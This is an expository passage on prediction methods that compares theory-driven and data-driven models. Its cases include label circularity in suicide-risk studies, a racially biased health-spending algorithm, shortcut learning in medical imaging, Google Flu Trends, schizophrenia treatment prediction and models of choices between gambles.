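Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives*, object to the labels in almost all machine-learning studies of suicide risk on social media. Researchers had assessed posts rather than people, counting users as at risk if they wrote something explicitly suicidal and as safe if they didn't. One study even used comments on the page of somebody who had died by suicide as its sign of risk.

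To see what this does, take 1,000 imaginary users, of whom 100 are really at risk. Thirty of those write openly about suicide and 70 stay silent. Among the other 900, 45 post a song lyric or a dark joke that sounds suicidal. Raters who see only the posts label 75 users as suicidal. Now give the same posts to a model that recognises suicidal language exactly as the raters do:

| | Judged by the raters' labels | Judged by the users' real state |
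|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 30% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 40% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.625 |

The AUC is inflated because the words that produced the label are also the model's input. Badian and colleagues point out that the two groups' posts therefore differ by definition. The 45 false alarms go undetected because nobody assessed the people who wrote the posts, and the 70 silent users count as correct predictions. Testing the model on another platform wouldn't help if raters labelled those posts in the same way. Silence may be more common than in this example, since the at-risk users in Ophir and colleagues' study hardly ever mentioned suicide directly in their posts.

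Studies of other conditions provide some evidence of this circularity. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* describes a study that identified people with generalised anxiety disorder by their tweets announcing the diagnosis, and reported 85% precision at a false-positive rate of 10%. When other researchers identified people by their membership of a mental health forum and analysed their posts on other forums, accuracy was substantially worse. Part of that drop may be a real loss of information, because people write less about their health on other forums. But a tool for finding people who have told nobody about their condition would face the same loss.

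Theory can give researchers a definition to check the label against, even when the model is data-driven. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, found that many papers neither defined the condition they were predicting nor drew on clinical theory to define it.

### Does a questionnaire solve the problem?

Badian and colleagues labeled 841 Facebook users by the users' own answers to the Columbia scale. These labels don't depend on what people post, so silent users can count as at risk and people who post dark jokes can count as safe. Their model predicted high risk from the users' photos alone, with an AUC of 0.72.

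But the questionnaire needs the same scrutiny as the raters. The participants were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the team had already excluded 341 people who failed checks for careless or fake answers. Of the remaining 841, 92 met the definition of high risk. If only 3% of the people who were not at high risk had ticked a wrong box, they would account for about 23 of the 92, or a quarter. Random slips like these would make a model look worse than it is, because they are unrelated to what people post. Errors related to posting are more worrying. People who are open about distress on Facebook may also be more open on a form, and a model could then partly be predicting openness. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* warns that self-reports suffer from biases in memory and self-presentation, and describes clinical assessment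 as the only method that has so far produced representative labels.

The photos came from the year before the questionnaire, and the study didn't follow anyone afterwards. Earlier research has linked answers on the Columbia scale to later suicidal behaviour, but the label doesn't record whether someone later attempted suicide. According to the interpersonal theory, only people with the capability for suicide act on the desire, so even a perfect model of suicidal thoughts would group many people who will never attempt suicide with those who will.

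Hospital records of attempts are also incomplete, because they miss people who never seek treatment. The best label depends on how the prediction will be used. Present distress is a reasonable target for a service that offers people someone to talk to, but a poor one for estimating deaths.

### Spending as a measure of illness

The best-documented label failure comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

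The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted spending fairly. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and at any given score they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. An accurate prediction of spending had to understate their illness because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White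 patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same inputs, by the same method, and varied only the label:

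| Label | Share of all spending in the model's top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three look like reasonable models of who needs care, but the choice among them can nearly double the share of Black patients. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

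The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index combining health and spending, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement follows from the design, because the new label included the kind of health measure the researchers used to judge it. A count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health that depends on diagnoses, so if Black patients more often go undiagnosed, the true gap was larger.

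A theory-driven score with weights fixed in advance would not have picked up the spending gap this way. But anyone who tested how well it predicted spending would have concluded that it was the worse model.

### Right label, wrong evidence

Even with a good label, a model can learn a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has no connection with the disease. This is called shortcut learning. For example, 90% of the COVID-19 X-rays in a dataset might come from a hospital that prints a small letter in the corner of each image, and 90% of the other X-rays from a hospital that doesn't. A model that used only the letter would have an AUC of 0.90 on both training and held-out images. At a third hospital that prints the letter on every X-ray, its AUC would be 0.50, no better than chance.

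Early in the pandemic, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays that was representative of those in dozens of published studies. They then varied it slightly, eventually auditing hundreds of models. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that performance dropped on new datasets, so they looked for the cause. According to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, the models had used features specific to each dataset, such as text markers and the patient's position, and ignored clinically significant signs.

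Testing a model on data from other hospitals won't expose a shortcut that every hospital shares. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network whose AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. A model that recognises drains finds patients whom doctors have already treated, and it would do so at almost any hospital. Testing the model separately on untreated patients would expose the shortcut.

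Researchers can also check the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that respond only to a single image property, such as sharpness. If such a detector can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the dataset contains a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

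### Shortcuts in current medical models

Many newer systems build on foundation models pretrained on very large collections of images. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten that turn microscope images of tissue into embeddings. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways, so an image carries traces of where it came from. For each of 2,000 image patches, they took the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated:

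robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre

Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. A logistic regression on the embeddings of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83%. When a classifier that copied the labels of the most similar images got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading images came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Kömen and colleagues later analysed 20 models and found none fully robust, according to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

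However, an embedding can contain the hospital's identity without a diagnosis depending on it, so tests on patients from elsewhere are more informative. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a study that adapted a model called UNI to images of brain tumours, either by retraining the whole network or by leaving it unchanged and fitting a simple classifier to its embeddings. The two methods worked about equally well on local cases, but the simple classifier did better on cases from outside. Foundation models still seem to be an improvement on older convolutional networks. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with the older networks and found them consistently more robust, although the largest were no better than the mid-sized ones.

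The most direct evidence comes from changing an image and seeing how the prediction changes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu et al., 2026) searched thousands of concepts for those that most affected how OpenFlamingo, a small open model, classified skin lesions. Among the top concepts were "tattoo" and "purpura", which responded to the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When the researchers added ink marks to images of plain skin, the model gave a higher probability of cancer. With worked examples in the prompt, the effect persisted on darker skin but disappeared on lighter skin, so a check on one group or one prompt could have missed it. Concept ranking needs access to a model's internals, which rules out most of the leading commercial models. *RoentMod* (2025) altered real chest X-rays in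 a similar way and also found signs of shortcuts.

Researchers can test commercial models by leaving out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models from late 2025 on six benchmarks of visual questions, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average and often described the missing images in detail. That figure partly reflects guessing. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with the image would keep 42% of its accuracy by choosing at random. A second result is harder to attribute to guessing. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and on the held-out questions it beat every leading model and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

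The text-only model had learned patterns in how people and software wrote the questions, and the held-out questions had the same patterns. Its score measured familiarity with the benchmark, so a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray. This doesn't show that the leading models ignore images when they have them, since images did raise their accuracy.

### When a theory's own features mislead

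A theory-driven model is unlikely to use a printed letter or an ink mark, because nobody would choose one as an input. Its inputs can be wrong in other ways, and their sensible names make the errors harder to notice.

Word lists ignore context. "I have never felt like a burden" adds to a count of burdensomeness phrases, and "another fantastic night alone with the ceiling" adds to a count of cheerful words. A rule that reverses the count after "never" helps with the first sentence, but not with sarcasm or with someone quoting a friend. These errors can make a useful phrase much less predictive. Suppose people at risk use a phrase sincerely twice in every 10,000 words, other people never do, and everyone uses it in some other sense eight times. The list then counts ten uses for people at risk and eight for everyone else. If counts vary only by chance and each user has written 10,000 words,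 counting only the sincere uses would give an AUC of 0.93, but the list's AUC is about 0.68. A network that processes whole sentences could recover some of the difference.

Constructs also overlap, which makes it hard to know which one a model is measuring. Say that the desire to die depends on hopelessness and not at all on burdensomeness, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. A researcher measures burdensomeness perfectly, but only 60% of the variation in the hopelessness scores reflects real hopelessness. With everything in standard units and a true effect of 1 for hopelessness, a regression on a very large sample gives:

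weight of hopelessness = 0.45

weight of burdensomeness = 0.52

The construct with no effect gets the larger weight because its score tracks hopelessness more closely than the hopelessness questionnaire does. So when burdensomeness outperforms another construct in a regression, as it did in the childhood trauma study, the reason may be how accurately the questionnaires measure each construct. In that case, predictions for similar people would still be sound, but a clinic that used the weights to choose what to treat would choose wrongly.

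A construct can overlap with the outcome too. The Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire, a respected psychological scale, measures burdensomeness partly by asking whether people think their death would be a relief to others. Someone considering suicide is likely to agree, so the item predicts suicidal thoughts partly by measuring them, which is the same circularity as with rated posts.

A theory may leave out something important. In the interpersonal theory, other risk factors, such as heavy drinking, matter mainly because they influence its constructs. Researchers can test this by adding drinking to a model that already contains the constructs. If predictions for new people improve, either the theory is incomplete or the questionnaires measure its constructs badly. An omission may also affect some groups more than others. If the missing factor matters mostly for older men, the model may work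 well for young women but less well for older men, and this difference won't show in an average AUC.

Finally, the theory may be wrong. Researchers can measure a construct perfectly and find that it predicts nothing, as Schafer and colleagues roughly found for biological theories of suicide. Testing on held-out data will reveal this, provided that the theory wasn't used to define the label. If raters who believe in the interpersonal theory judge which posts are dangerous, a burdensomeness score will predict their judgements whether or not burdensomeness leads anybody to suicide. The ranking by Shimgekar and colleagues assumes the theory by treating posts with all three risk factors as the most dangerous, so it can't confirm the theory.

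When a theory-based feature fails, it can also be unclear whether the theory or the measurement is wrong. Badian and colleagues used a neural network to score how well photos matched descriptions such as "a photo of sad people". Users at high risk scored lower on this description than other users, the reverse of what the theory suggests. Perhaps people at risk avoid posting such photos, or perhaps the score doesn't measure sadness. The scores shift with the wording of the description, and the team checked the wording on only ten images.

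| Failure | Which approach is more exposed | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The label stands for something else, such as spending | Data-driven, because it learns the label's errors | Compare the health of people with equal scores, group by group |
| The inputs contain the evidence behind the label | Both: rated posts and overlapping questionnaires | Remove the shared posts or questions and test again |
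| Shortcuts | Data-driven, especially with raw images | Test at new hospitals and on cases without the mark, or add the mark to other images |
| Words out of context | Theory-driven word lists | Have people read a sample of the matches |
| Overlapping constructs | Theory-driven | Measure each construct in a second way and compare the weights |
| A missing factor | Theory-driven | Add the factor and see whether predictions for new people improve |
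| A wrong theory | Theory-driven | Predict an outcome that the theory did not help to define |

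## Which kind of model keeps working when people or conditions change?

The X-ray model that relied on a printed letter was useless at a hospital that printed the letter on every image. This is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data developers train a model on and the data people later use it on. Distribution shift can also ruin a model that has good labels and no shortcuts. Whether theory helps depends largely on what has changed.

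### Two kinds of shift

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model mostly on middle-aged patients, and a hospital in a retirement town adopts it. 80-year-olds with the same symptoms have the same risk in both places, but the training data contained few people that age.

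The relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes can also change. If a new antibiotic halves every patient's risk of death, the old model will overstate that risk, even if the new patients have the same ages, symptoms and blood test results as the old ones. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues call this model shift in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2023).

The probability that a patient has measurements x and outcome y is P(x) × P(y given x). Covariate shift changes P(x), and model shift changes P(y given x). In practice, both often change when a model is used in a new place.

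After a pure covariate shift, the old data are still correct but may contain little information about the cases that now matter, so the model has to extrapolate. A theory can provide a formula for doing so. If there is a model shift, the old data are wrong about the new population, and any method that fitted them closely will carry the error over, whether or not it started from a theory.

### Gambles in 44 groups of people

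Economics has some of the best evidence on this. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages. Liang also worked with Andrews and Fudenberg to test whether such an advantage holds when the models are applied to new people.

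The data came from 44 subject pools in 14 experimental economics papers, with an average of about 2,750 observations per pool. Participants stated their certainty equivalents for gambles with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person considers exactly as good as the gamble. For example, a cautious person might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.

The most flexible of the theories tested was cumulative prospect theory. It values a gamble that pays z₁ with probability p, and otherwise z₂, as:

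value = w(p) × v(z₁) + [1 − w(p)] × v(z₂)

For gains, v(z) = z^α, so an extra dollar usually matters less when the prize is already large. Losses have their own exponent, β. The function w(p) = δp^γ ÷ [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ] can describe people who treat small probabilities as larger than they are, as buyers of lottery tickets seem to do. Researchers estimate only four numbers from the data, α, β, γ and δ. The older expected utility theory uses the true probabilities and has one number to estimate. The two black boxes in the comparison were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts a new case mainly from similar past ones.

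Some pools are harder to predict than others, because people in them disagree more about the same gamble. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues defined:

normalised transfer error = error on a new pool, after fitting the model to an old pool ÷ lowest error that any of the methods achieves when fitted to the new pool itself

A value of 1 means the transferred model does as well as the best method fitted directly to the new pool, and a value of 3 means its error is three times as large. The calculation covers all 44 × 43 = 1,892 pairings of one pool for training with another for testing.

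| Model | Average error within a pool, relative to the random forest | Normalised transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

Within pools, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. Across pools, all four methods did about equally well in their best cases, but the black boxes did much worse in their bad cases. Expected utility was the least accurate method within pools, but it had the lowest upper limit on error across them.

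Andrews and colleagues report that the forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs and had a similar error in many others. But prospect theory was rarely much worse than the forest, while the forest's error was in one case almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

### Why the black boxes transferred badly

Andrews and colleagues doubt that the forest transferred worse only because it had learned quirks of its training pool, such as a preference for prizes containing the digit 8, since the black boxes didn't always transfer worse. Thirty of the pools came from a single study in 30 countries. Participants in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 gambles, and those in the other valued 23 of them. When the analysis was limited to these 30 pools, the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. The normalised errors still differed somewhat, but the forest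 and prospect theory were much closer than before.

Chinese and Nigerian participants may value the same gamble differently. Such a difference, called model shift, hurts every method's predictions about equally. The black-box models did badly when the gambles changed.

An example adapted from Andrews and colleagues shows why. Suppose the only training data come from people who value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this exactly if the utility of z dollars is about z^0.576. A decision tree fits it equally well by predicting $3 for every gamble.

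When we apply both models to a group that values the same gamble at $4, both predict $3 and are wrong by $1. A new gamble has a 10% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays $10, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble can't pay less than $10. Expected utility predicts about $10.87. Its formula links the two gambles, so one answer about the old gamble helps predict the value of the new one.

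Information about the gambles alone, without anybody's answers, predicted much of the difference between the forest's error and prospect theory's. It reduced the squared error in predicting the ratio of the two errors by 70%. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training pool. Forests trained on any of the three pools where it didn't vary could not learn that larger prizes are worth more, and their error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For the other training pools, the average ratio was about 1.4.

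Those three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%. Since only 5% of pairs lie above the 95th percentile, the forest's upper limit of 6.42 is probably due largely to them. Few people would train a forest on gambles that all have the same prizes and then use it for other prizes, so the average ratio of 1.4 elsewhere is a better guide to ordinary use. The theory still does better by that measure. When the researchers trained on three pools at a time instead of one, the forest's range shrank a lot, but prospect theory kept its advantage.

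More data from the same pool would not have had this effect, because a million answers about one gamble cover no more of the possible gambles than a hundred answers do. How well a model works when people or conditions change also depends on how varied the cases are, so the number of cases can be a poor guide, even though it mattered so much in the earlier calculations on bias and variance.

### Google Flu Trends

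Google Flu Trends was a data-driven system that failed publicly. It estimated what share of American doctor visits in the current week were for flu-like illness, before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure. To build it, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 terms that matched best.

If those data points had been independent, chance could not have produced a close match, because the best of 50 million random series would have had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the flu figures. But the figures covered only a few winters, so any search that rises in winter would match them well. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand, and other searches that tracked winter more than flu may have remained.

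*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of Google's flu model. Google fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007, and its estimates for 2007 to 2008 had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 the model missed the swine flu, which spread outside the usual season. Google then increased the number of search variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. After two more updates, Google shut the system down in 2015.

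A test on one more ordinary winter could not have revealed either problem. Swine flu broke the link between flu and the time of year. The later overestimates probably had several causes, including people searching because of news reports rather than illness. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the system's best-known critics, also points to changes Google made to its search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches, and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a fever. Either change could lead to more flu searches without any more flu.

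The critics' other complaint was that the engineers had ignored past CDC reports. In their own analysis, published in 2014, they measured how far each method's estimates were from the official share of visits, on average:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Earlier CDC reports and the time of year | 0.31 |
| Both combined, with corrections for Google's recent errors | 0.23 |

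The combination had a quarter less error than the CDC-based method alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Forecasters could also use the old reports to notice when Google's estimates had drifted and correct them.

### A rule with one data point

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler method with no parameters to fit. It predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's official figure. Over all the weeks from March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

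The CDC revises its published figures, so the rule was tested here on slightly better data than a forecaster would have had at the time. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. A regression that refitted two numbers every week had a slightly smaller error than the rule, 0.24. The rule also can't be used until Friday, when the CDC publishes the previous week's figure. But the critics had found that even official figures three weeks old gave better estimates than Google's.

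Katsikopoulos and colleagues present this as a success for psychological theory, because people facing rapid change tend to rely on their most recent experience. But that theory is about how people make forecasts. The rule doesn't represent influenza infection or immunity, and it can never anticipate a turning point. If the share goes 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, its forecast is one percentage point too low every week. Its errors don't build up, however, because each new report replaces the last.

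Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that complex models should be tested against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity makes forecasts accurate. Adaptability may explain it instead. One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results supports Castle. They also tried predicting that each week would match the same week a year earlier, a rule that is just as simple but adapts slowly. Its average error was 0.73, almost twice Google's. Flu Trends is therefore weak evidence that theory-driven models work better when people or conditions change. It is stronger evidence for checking a model against new outcomes and updating it, which forecasters can also do with a data-driven model.

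### Schizophrenia trials

Patients in different clinical trials can differ in age, country and length of illness, even when they have the same diagnosis and take similar drugs. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Adam Chekroud and colleagues tested whether models could predict accurately despite such differences. They used more than 200 variables to predict which of 1,513 patients in five antipsychotic drug trials would improve within four weeks.

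PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reports that models were 66% to 77% accurate in the trial they were developed on, but no better than 50% in the other trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth raised accuracy only to about 54%. Chekroud attributed the poor results in new trials to models learning the idiosyncrasies of small datasets.

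Overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its data, could cause such a drop even if the trials were alike. With 303 patients, the average size of these trials, and 200 variables unrelated to the outcome, an ordinary regression would on average account for 66% (200/302) of the variation in the outcomes it was fitted to, but it couldn't predict outcomes for new patients, even those from the same trial. Chekroud's models had a penalty or other protection against overfitting, so they would have overfitted less, but perhaps still enough to cause a drop.

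Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, tested this explanation with 18 trials, including the original five. They kept only 33 predictors: the patient's scores on the 30 items of a standard symptom scale, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. They then added as many as 184 simulated variables that carried no information. The training and test patients came from the same mix of trials, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 50% for guessing.

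| Model | 33 predictors | With useless variables added |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 58% | 54% |
| Random forest | 61% | 53% |

The figures in the last column nearly match those Chekroud and colleagues reported for pooled trials. So having too many variables could have caused the failure by itself, although this doesn't prove that it did. The original variables may have carried a little information, unlike the simulated ones, which carried none. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), an early version of the project, lists blood counts, urine tests and vital signs alongside the symptom scores.

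Hieronymus and colleagues then combined five algorithms, using the 33 predictors, and tested the combined model on whole trials left out of training. For 16 of the 18 trials, accuracy was within the range expected if the trials had not differed. Balanced accuracy was 68% on three further trials that had played no part in building the models. Patients in those three trials knew they would not receive a placebo, and fewer of them dropped out, so their outcomes may have been easier to predict. The researchers say even this accuracy is far from clinically useful.

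### Would theory have done better?

The 33 predictors show that choosing inputs in advance can help, but the choice was based on little theory. The researchers chose them partly because the same variables had looked promising in earlier and preliminary analyses, and the knowledge behind the choice was mostly that present symptoms predict later ones. Some prior knowledge is still valuable, because an algorithm can't try all of the more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 33 variables from 217.

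The outcome was also closely related to the inputs. Patients counted as in remission if they scored no worse than "mild" on eight items of the symptom scale, and their starting scores on those items were among the predictors. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that the models may mainly have identified patients who were already close to the threshold. That pattern should hold in almost any trial, and a model can use it without a theory of how antipsychotics work.

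Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, got models to transfer while starting from a longer list of 91 variables. They used two very different groups: 594 people with established schizophrenia (average age 41) and 323 people in a first episode of psychosis (average age 26). After three months, 31% of the first group and 68% of the second were in remission.

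| Training group | Balanced accuracy in the same group | Balanced accuracy in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| First episode | 62.4% | 65.7% |

A data-driven model can therefore carry over between quite different groups of patients. Coutts and colleagues also used the data to select eight or nine variables for a smaller version, which reached 65.3%, but they tested it on more people with established schizophrenia, not on a different population. The full models were much worse at predicting the percentage change in a patient's symptoms, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.20 in the other group. Again, it was easier to predict who would be fairly well than who would improve.

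None of these studies compares a theory of antipsychotic response with a data-driven model on the same unseen trials. A fair test would fix the theory's predictors before anyone looked at the outcomes, and would compare both models with a baseline that uses starting severity. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) found in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* that even ordinary models are rarely tested in new settings in psychiatry. For now, the best guess is that a short list of sensible predictors would have done somewhat better than 200 variables, as much because the list was short as because of any theory behind it.

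### When a theory travels

A theory helps in a new setting if it describes a mechanism that works the same way there. In the earlier pneumonia example, asthma added 5 points to the risk of death and intensive care removed 15, but a regression that ignored the type of care gave asthma a weight of −4. At a hospital that sends only 30% of asthmatics to intensive care instead of 80%, and still 20% of other patients, the correct weight for the same regression is:

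5 − 15 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 3.5 points

The weight changes sign even though the disease and the treatment are the same. A model that represents both effects separately needs only the new hospital's admission rates to predict correctly there. A model that keeps the weight of −4 would fail, and would fail just as badly if the weight came from a theory that asthma protects the lungs.

A theory drawn from one population can fail in another, just as a data-driven model can. Suppose psychologists find that, among American students, feeling like a burden predicts suicidal thoughts better than loneliness does, and they build a theory around that ranking. If the ranking depends on how students live, the theory may fail among retired farmers for the same reason that a regression fitted to students would.

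Prospect theory transferred well between subject pools, but everyone in them was valuing simple gambles with stated probabilities, the type of problem economists had long used to develop such theories. The results don't establish that it would transfer equally well to decisions about insurance or careers. Other theories and hybrids need their own tests, such as testing weather models on storms stronger than any in their training record, or testing BEAST-GB, a hybrid model of choices between gambles, on new experiments.

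When the mechanism is stable but its strength varies, a theory also has the advantage of needing little re-estimation. A black box needs more data from the new setting but also gains more from them. In the gambles study, the 95th percentile of the forest's transfer error was 6.4 times its error when refitted to the new pool, compared with 1.8 times for prospect theory and 1.3 for expected utility. These figures exaggerate the forest's gain, because the researchers measured the refitted error on the same data used for refitting. Still, the reason to prefer a theory is much weaker for someone who can collect plenty of outcomes in the new setting than for someone who must make predictions there on the first day.

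## Does a learning algorithm predict better when given a theory's own predictions?

A researcher can run a theory such as prospect theory on every case and give its predictions to a learning algorithm, such as a random forest, as one more feature. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, call such a prediction a "foresight". In a choice between gambles A and B, the foresight might be 0.42, the share of people who should pick B according to the theory. They call a feature an "insight" if it represents one of the tendencies that go into a theory. One insight for the same choice is the chance that A pays more than B minus the chance that B pays more than A.

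A theory's prediction adds no information, because it is calculated from the same payoffs and probabilities that the algorithm already has. With unlimited data, a flexible algorithm could learn whatever is useful in the prediction. If the prediction helps, it is because the algorithm has too few cases to learn the calculation itself. It could help a lot. Decision trees split on one number at a time, so they are bad at multiplication, and even an expected value requires multiplying each payoff by its probability.

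A 1972 study gave some reason to doubt that a theory's predictions would help a learning algorithm. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn showed pathologists biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The pathologists named the tissue characteristics that they thought mattered for survival, and also gave an overall judgement of how long each patient would live. As Plonsky and colleagues recount, a formula combining the characteristics was far more accurate than the overall judgements, and adding those judgements to the formula didn't always improve it. A theory's prediction is likewise one way of combining several tendencies, and a modern algorithm might combine them better.

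### How BEAST predicts a choice

The best-documented hybrids of this kind use a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, built to cover 14 known quirks of human choice at once. Unlike prospect theory, it has no curve that distorts probabilities. It simulates people who compare the expected values of two gambles and also imagine a few possible outcomes. A simulated person picks B if:

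(expected value of B − expected value of A) + (average imagined payoff of B − average imagined payoff of A) + noise > 0

The noise is smaller when the choice looks trivial. The imagined outcomes, or draws, come in four kinds. Suppose option A pays 3 for sure, and option B pays 4 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. B's expected value is 3.2, so it starts with an advantage of 0.2.

| Kind of draw | How the person imagines B | Chance that B comes out ahead |
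|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 with probability 80%, otherwise 0 | 80% |
| Equal weights | 4 or 0, equally likely | 50% |
| Sign only | A gain, as good as the sure 3, with probability 80%, otherwise nothing | 80% |
| Pessimistic | Always 0 | 0% |

Without the noise, and with all four kinds equally common, 52.5% of people who make a single draw would pick B. People who make two draws pick B only if both favour it, because one bad draw is enough to put them off. For example, imagining 4 once and 0 once gives 0.2 + (1 − 3)/2 = −0.8. Both draws favour B 0.525² = 28% of the time. If half of the people make one draw and half make two, about 40% pick B.

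In the experiment by Erev and colleagues, 42% chose B. Participants then learned after each choice what both options had paid, and the share choosing B rose to 60%. In BEAST, feedback makes people more sensitive to immediate regret, so they lean towards whichever option is better most of the time. The simplified version would predict 72% if every draw became unbiased, but the full model shifts only partway towards unbiased draws.

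The near match at 40% means little, because the one-or-two-draw rule is there only to simplify the arithmetic. The rise is more interesting because the description of the gamble never changed, so a theory that assumes people understand and believe the description doesn't explain why they would change their minds.

### The 2018 competition

Plonsky, Erev and three colleagues organised CPC18, an open competition to predict choices like these. Participants in the experiments faced each pair of gambles 25 times, with feedback after the first five. Entrants received data on 210 pairs and had to predict the share of people choosing B in each of five blocks of trials for 60 new pairs. They submitted their code before the organisers revealed the new pairs, so nobody could tune a model to them. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models by the deadline.

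The organisers converted each model's error into an "equivalent number of observations": how many people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. Suppose people's choice rates have a variance of S² around the true average. The average of n people then misses the true average by S²/n in expected squared error. A model is therefore worth n people when its own squared error equals S²/n. The recorded averages came from 120 people each and have sampling error too, which must be subtracted:

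equivalent number = S² ÷ (model's mean squared error − S²/120)

An S² of 0.1126 reproduces the published scores, and also allows them to be translated into a typical miss in percentage points.

| Model | Equivalent number of observations | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
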